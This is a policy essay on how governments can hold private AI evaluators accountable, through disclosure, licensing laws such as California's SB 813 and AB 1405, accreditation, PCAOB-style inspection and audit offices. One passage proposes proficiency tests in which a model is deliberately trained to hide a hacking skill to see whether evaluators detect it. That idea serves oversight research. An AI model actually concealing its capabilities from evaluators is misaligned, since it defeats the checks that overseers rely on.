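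| Findings relevant to deployment and use | Companies that build on the model, and insurers | Whether the safeguards hold in a particular laboratory product, without the developer's secrets |
| Anonymous, aggregate insights | Standards bodies, researchers who check methods, certifiers, legislators and the public | How often experts disagreed across many such studies, without naming a model |
| Public assurance statement | Everyone | What the firm tested, the overall result and its limitations |

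Under a government contract, the ministry would replace the overseer in the first tier and receive the full findings. Because the ministry also commissioned the study, a separate body should receive them too.

The public statement would be more useful if it said how many people succeeded with and without the model. "The model gave some help" is almost impossible to assess, but a statistician could check "nine of 30 people succeeded with the model and three of 30 without it", which reveals nothing dangerous. If the model made no difference and 12 people were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least nine of them in the group with the model about one time in 20. The result is suggestive, so a larger study would be worth paying for. The statement should also name the firm, its customer and any developers it works for, none of which is on Kalkar and colleagues' list of required contents.

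A bigger weakness is that legislators get only anonymous, aggregate insights. A committee could learn that experts often disagree about biological plans, but not that they disagreed about a particular model or that the ministry ignored the result. Bovens's chain of accountability would break when a representative asked about a specific case. Committee members with security clearance could read the full report in private, much as some legislatures already do with intelligence.

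Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to record a plan before they start, including the question, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators would have to explain any later changes and keep exploratory results separate from planned ones. A reader with the plan and the final report could notice if the firm had planned for 100 volunteers but stopped at 60 when the results suited it. If a developer withheld something important, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to decide, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding it.

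The scheme leaves open who decides what is secret. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection a developer's information needs. Developers won't grant access without enough protection, but too much lets them suppress findings. A contract could at least let someone other than the developer and the evaluator decide what is secret.

### What disclosure would expose

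Disclosure works best against failures that a layperson can recognise. Valliance needed no technical skill to see that zero trials was a poor result for a much-publicised agreement. Anyone who reads the FutureHouse notice can ask why there was no competition. A public list of evaluators' owners would have shown Meta's stake in Scale to people who don't follow business news.

Many failures in the testing itself would remain hidden. A tester who gives up too early can publish a truthful report of three attacks, and only a specialist would know that ten is more usual. The public cannot find a mistake in a test question that is kept secret. Readers also cannot tell from a report what its writer left out. A reader of the Building Research Establishment's Celotex reports would have needed the test records or a witness to learn about the boards the reports omitted. If an agency never asks about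 a danger, there is no document about it for the public to request.

Readers also need to be able to act on what they learn. A journalist can embarrass a ministry but cannot make it repeat a test. Even an official auditor may struggle when a private company controls the data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency failed to provide a credible and complete set on time, which delayed later audits.

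## Licences, inspections and oversight bodies for evaluators

Michigan's auditor general had the right to ask for the data but could not get a reliable set in time. Anyone who oversees AI evaluators will face the same difficulty. A licensing office, an inspector or a parliamentary committee is useful only if it can tell good work from bad, see the evaluator's records and act when the work is bad. Most existing and proposed bodies lack at least one of these abilities.

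### What the licensing laws cover

California's governor signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how a firm can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants will have to show their qualifications and list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may still charge those companies market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result of the assessment.

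The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Grounds to consider include false statements in an application or report, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. A firm that loses its designation can still evaluate models, because SB 813 doesn't require developers to use an IVO.

Under the companion law, AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must keep its evidence for ten years and may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in whatever is being audited. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and a firm may not punish an employee who does so. If the agency has warned a firm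 and given it a chance to correct the problem, it can strike the firm off the register, which bars it from these audits, and refer it to the attorney general. The protection for employees may be the most valuable part because, as with the False Claims Act, misconduct may come to light only if a tester at the firm reports it.

California's final law is weaker on one important point than an earlier draft, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking one during the audit. The dropped rule most directly addressed an evaluator's main reason to be lenient, the hope of future work. Licensed accounting firms can follow their own profession's independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them, so an accounting firm and a nonprofit that did the same audit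 equally badly could answer to different bodies.

These laws would seldom reach a firm working under a government contract. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that someone needs to comply with California law. Measuring a model's hacking skill for CAISI or AISI isn't a covered audit. If California hired a firm to check whether a developer complied with the state's frontier AI law, the firm probably would have to register, because the definition covers work on behalf of a third party and doesn't exclude the state. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 813*, an earlier draft of the bill also covered assessments "conducted in accordance with an advanced safety standard", which could have included tests that no law required.

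The laws also differ in how much weight a private evaluator's opinion carries in court. In the first version of SB 813, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A private certificate would have changed other people's legal position, which is the kind of power that Cordelli thinks only public officials should hold. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut's HB 5222 seems closer to the original idea. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

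Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit from 2028, and the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. But according to Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the laws, Illinois has the only enacted audit scheme that names no authority to approve the auditors, so a developer would be the first to judge whether its auditor met these requirements.

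The two federal proposals would combine a duty with a licence. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft in June 2026, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July. Kalkar and colleagues still listed both as proposals in October. The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027.

| Measure | Status | Who approves the evaluator | What it requires | A firm working for a government agency |
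|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Government Operations Agency | Nothing of developers; IVOs report yearly to the agency and legislature | May apply for the title, but doesn't need it |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps a register | Auditors of compliance with state law must register | Covered only if it audits such compliance |
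| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Nothing of developers, who may volunteer | Apparently outside the scheme |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Not specified | Annual audits of large frontier developers | Apparently outside the scheme |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Mainly CAISI | Audits every six months | Covered only if it also does these audits |
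| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | Department of Commerce | Assessments of very large developers every six months | Covered only if it also does these assessments |

The federal draft would have CAISI license evaluators. CAISI also tests models itself and relies on Scale and SecureBio, so it could end up licensing its own partners. If it later withdrew a partner's licence for careless work, it would cast doubt on findings it had already used. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid this by forbidding the body that licenses evaluators to conduct any evaluations.

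Even without a law that covers its contractors, an agency can make a licence a condition of bidding, as public buyers often do with other professions. It can then treat the loss of the licence as a reason to end the contract. For now, hardly any licences for evaluators exist.

### Standards and accreditation

The value of a licence depends on the standard a firm must meet to get it. AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest thing evaluators have to a standard of their own. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, such as enough time and access, and the recusal of people who own shares in the developer. These conditions cover the evaluator's relationship with the developer more than the quality of the test, so an evaluator could meet them and still ask the wrong questions.

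AEF-1 is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it risks little more than its reputation. A government could change that by adding one sentence to a contract. If AISI required a supplier to meet AEF-1, breaching the standard would also breach the contract, and AISI could withhold payment. The contract would also need a clause on the supplier's independence from AISI, because AISI pays the supplier and, as a government agency, may prefer a particular finding.

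Older industries rely on accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a laboratory is competent to do particular work. The relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories of all kinds and requires them to validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty in their results and manage threats to their impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is specific to AI, but it covers bodies that certify a company's AI management system, the procedures by which the company governs its AI. A firm could do this certification well without ever testing a model by attacking it.

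ISO/IEC 17025 fits evaluation better, although accreditation usually covers a defined range of tests and evaluators of frontier models keep inventing new ones. More fundamentally, Kalkar and colleagues explain that showing an evaluator can apply a method correctly doesn't show that the method supports the conclusion. A laboratory could put 600 chemistry questions to a model, score every answer properly and report the uncertainty, and an official would still not know whether a good score means that the model could help someone make a weapon.

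Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have separate institutions test the methods, much as American forensic scientists have reviewed the evidence behind their own techniques. Evaluators would have to admit when no reliable method exists for a question. Ministers should be told this, even if it is awkward for an agency that had already promised them an answer.

They also borrow proficiency testing from forensic laboratories. An outside organiser sends a laboratory a sample whose contents the organiser already knows, preferably disguised as ordinary work, and checks whether the laboratory identifies them correctly. For AI, an organiser could train a model to have a particular hacking skill and hide it, then send the model to several evaluators as a routine job and check whether they find the skill. Evaluators might guess that an unfamiliar model was a test, though, and finding a planted skill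 in a small model is probably easier than finding a real one in a frontier model.

Accreditation can also fail. The Building Research Establishment, which helped Celotex with its cladding test, was accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the service's assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. An accreditor that reads a laboratory's procedures and accepts the laboratory's account of how it follows them will miss a manager who gives a customer friendly advice about a test.

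### How American inspectors check auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom showed that auditors had approved accounts they should have questioned. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, appoints its members, and approves its rules and budget. Each year, the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects other firms at least once every three years.

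Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They usually examine the parts of an audit most likely to contain mistakes, read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the work. A serious deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. The PCAOB reported such deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Those rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors focus on where they expect to find problems.

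Each PCAOB inspection report has a public part on individual audits and a confidential part on the firm's quality control. The PCAOB publishes the confidential part only if the firm fails to fix the quality-control problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to fix them. For serious misconduct, the PCAOB can fine a firm, bar an individual or cancel the firm's registration, which stops it from auditing public companies.

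Several studies suggest that inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, 2016) compared auditors who could expect a PCAOB inspection with auditors in countries whose governments refused to allow them. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. DeFond and Lennox (*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, 2017) found that auditors became more willing to report weak controls after inspectors had criticised their work. These measures are indirect, because researchers can rarely establish what a perfect audit would have found.

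Inspection would suit AI evaluation because an inspector can read logs that already exist, whereas repeating a test is expensive and requires the same version of the model. The logs would show whether a tester gave up after three attacks, counted refusals as failures or left out attempts that crashed.

Inspectors would not have to read every report. For the invented firm that was tempted to please a developer, leniency was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 8 percent. An inspector who checked one report in ten at random, and always recognised leniency, would exceed that threshold without any help from the ministry. If inspectors recognised only half of the lenient reports they read, they would have to check about one in six, or seven reports for an agency with 40 evaluations. Recognising leniency is the hard part, because evaluators lack the detailed standards auditors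 have on how much evidence is enough.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, and KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to review. The staff then revised some of the files for those audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating in training exams. AI evaluation is a far smaller profession, and its inspectors would almost certainly know the people they inspect, so it would be even more important to choose which evaluations to inspect at random and to keep the selection secret beforehand.

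An oversight body can also be denied access to the firms it inspects. For years the Chinese authorities stopped the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. They relented in 2022, after Congress passed a law that would force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges if the obstruction continued. An AI evaluator's logs contain a developer's secrets, and a confidentiality agreement that lets only the contracting agency see them would also shut out an inspector. The agency therefore has to secure the inspector's access before the work begins, though a developer that provides its model voluntarily may refuse.

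The PCAOB has never been as insulated from politics as its nonprofit status suggests. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss PCAOB members at will, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the provision out of the final law. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chair. Kalkar and colleagues were still recommending the PCAOB as a model in November 2026.

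### Two designs for AI

Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with tiered certificates and specialist endorsements. In the meantime, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of the quality of existing audits and publish the results. These studies could begin without a law, but an AI company that paid for a study of its own auditors would create another conflict of interest.

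Both the Federation of American Scientists and Kalkar and colleagues have proposed more detailed plans, which differ mainly in how much one institution should do. The Federation's clearinghouse would collect fees, assign auditors, accredit them against minimum benchmarks, oversee the firms directly and support new ones.

Kalkar and colleagues propose splitting these tasks among several bodies. One body would designate evaluators and inspect their work, and it could be a nonprofit, because a government agency is exposed to political changes, funding restrictions and limits on pay. A separately governed administrator would handle the money and assign the jobs. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access, and panels of other evaluators would review contested findings. Lawmakers rather than evaluators would decide which risks need evaluation.

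Under their plan, each designation would cover one kind of work, so a firm approved to evaluate AI tutors would need separate approval to test hacking skill. Inspectors would examine a random selection of evaluations, as well as those with the most serious consequences and any that drew a credible complaint. They would then accept the work, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its designation.

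The Federation's plan is simpler and would probably be quicker to set up. But a clearinghouse that accredits a firm, gives it a job and then judges its performance has some reason to find that it chose well. So does an agency that supervises its contractor closely, as AISI did with Pattern Labs. Kalkar and colleagues' division of labour deals with this better, but it needs several institutions at once, and they concede that many don't exist yet. They also place the fund administrator under the oversight body, so the separation is incomplete.

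Neither plan is designed for evaluators that governments hire. The inspection scheme would be fairly easy to extend, because an inspector can read a contractor's file the same way regardless of who paid for the work. Extending the power to assign jobs would be harder, because an agency that is accountable for a finding will want to choose who produces it. A reasonable compromise would let the agency choose the evaluator and have another body do the inspecting.

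### Public bodies that can already ask questions

Long-established government watchdogs, such as audit offices, have an advantage over a new licensing body because they can examine the agency as well as the contractor. If a contract didn't cover a danger, an inspector of evaluators might still find the work satisfactory, while an audit office could ask why the agency left it out.

| Body | What it can check | What it can do |
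|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, UK | A department's accounts, and whether it spent money economically and effectively | Report to Parliament, whose Public Accounts Committee can question officials |
| Government Accountability Office, US | Federal programmes and the records of many contractors | Report to Congress and recommend changes |
| Inspector general, US | Waste, fraud and abuse in one department, with power to subpoena documents | Report to the department and Congress; refer crimes to prosecutors |
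| Legislative committee | Whatever its members choose within their remit | Hold hearings, publish criticism, propose laws or budget cuts |
| European Court of Auditors | EU spending, including records held by those who receive EU money | Report publicly; pass suspected fraud to investigators |
| European Ombudsman | Maladministration by EU institutions | Investigate complaints and make recommendations that are not binding |

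None of these bodies can cancel a contract or strike off an evaluator. Like the ombudsman in Bovens's account, they rely on embarrassment and on the politicians who read their reports. The National Audit Office also may not question the merits of a policy, so it could ask whether DSIT got good value from the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities, but not whether the government should worry about autonomous AI. The Government Accountability Office's right to see a contractor's records comes largely from clauses in procurement contracts, and Scale's unpaid research agreement with CAISI may not contain such a clause.

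Inspectors general are less independent than their title implies. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the officials.

These bodies' published work on AI has mostly been about subjects other than private evaluators. The National Audit Office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) covered departments' own use of AI. The European Court of Auditors' May 2024 report on the EU's AI ambitions covered investment and coordination, and came out before the AI Office had advertised its six lots. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee came closer in the same month. It was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given AISI access to models before release, and asked the government to name any that had refused. Its request was about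 AISI's power over developers, not the quality of Faculty's or Pattern Labs' work.

One likely reason is that the contracts are small. Publicly recorded British contracts for AI evaluation total less than £10 million, and an audit office normally looks for larger sums. But a £300,000 contract can shape what a government believes about a much larger risk. An audit office could test the system by following one evaluation from the choice of risk to the minister's decision and hiring an outside specialist to read the logs. It would learn more from this than from another survey of the government's AI strategy.

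### The AI Act's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act is a public body with the technical skill that audit offices usually lack. It advises the AI Office and helps develop evaluation methods. Its members may not work for AI providers during their term, and the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) set the same rule for candidates at the time they applied.

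Candidates had to declare their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the past five years, along with their current investments and the relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it selects and can dismiss a member who stops being independent. The five-year period is much longer than the 12-month minimum for experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. It would take little effort to make the lead staff of FAR.AI's group or Technopolis fill in the panel's form, and the public would then know about their ties to developers.

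The tasks listed in the call do not include reviewing contractors' work, though some of the panel's members could certainly do it. The AI Office also has a good deal of influence over the panel. It shares the panel's secretariat with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the secretariat manages conflicts of interest and chooses members for each task after consulting the chair. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If the AI Office does not want to hear that a contractor's test is flawed, it can choose not to request a review.

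Even without a request, the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk and, with the secretariat's agreement, hold hearings with outsiders. It must publish the conclusions of these hearings, which could include a critical review of the tests. The panel would need to see the tests first, and the Commission wants them kept private, so members would have to work under their duty of professional secrecy and publish only general findings.

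### A small profession that writes its own rules

All these schemes need people who understand evaluation, and most such people work for evaluators or developers. *Ecosystem Requirements*, published by NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, described a "substantial gap" between the demand for people to put responsible AI into practice and the supply. A body that draws its staff, standards and advice from the firms it oversees may come to share their views, which political scientists call capture.

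California's law shows how this can start. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, as the source of the bill. The bill directs the agency to consider standards written by AI auditors and AI companies, and to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. None of this is improper, and an agency with no experience of evaluation should consult these people. But the affected public has a smaller role, because the agency consults consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate".

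Congress faced a similar problem with accountants and allowed only two of the PCAOB's five members to be, or to have been, certified public accountants. A board for AI evaluators could likewise give a minority of seats to people from the field and the rest to people who know about auditing, public health or insurance. The members from outside the field would need their own technical staff, or the minority would dominate the board's discussions.

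Licensing may also protect established firms from new competitors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would require assessors to have a track record in red-teaming and strong internal security. Both requirements are sensible, but they favour firms that developers have already given access. Most of the bidders for the contract that Rethink Priorities won were small or medium-sized, and some might not have qualified for a demanding licence.

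*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after Congress created the PCAOB. By the study's measures, the firms that left were worse than those that stayed, so the public may have lost little. AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations rather than thousands, so losing even five good ones would make it harder to get a second opinion. Kalkar and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for small firms, grants for new ones and joint bids in which one organisation is responsible for the whole. Designating evaluators by type of work would also help, since a small team of virologists could then qualify for biology alone.

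Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both worry that audits will turn into box-ticking. Rapid progress in AI makes this more likely. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, while Kalkar et al. find that leading developers release a new model about every two months. Within a year, models went from solving none of AISI's expert hacking exercises to solving most of them. If a licence had required evaluators to use a particular set of those exercises, it would soon have certified them for running a test that no longer distinguished the best models.

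The laws differ in how directly they deal with outdated evaluation methods. California's agency must review its criteria regularly, but AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and new methods usually take time to become widely recognised. A bill in Ohio, HB 628, is more direct and would let the attorney general withdraw an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete. The attorney general's office would have to recognise when that had happened, and evaluators would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

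Rules about process stay useful for longer than lists of tests. A rule that evaluators must record every attempt, say whether the model was still improving at the limit and explain why they stopped would have been as useful in 2023 as it is now. Findings can also carry an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption behind them fails, for example because the developer has changed the model. A contracting agency could already put such a condition on the first page of its reports, so that a minister reading last year's evaluation could tell that it no longer applied.
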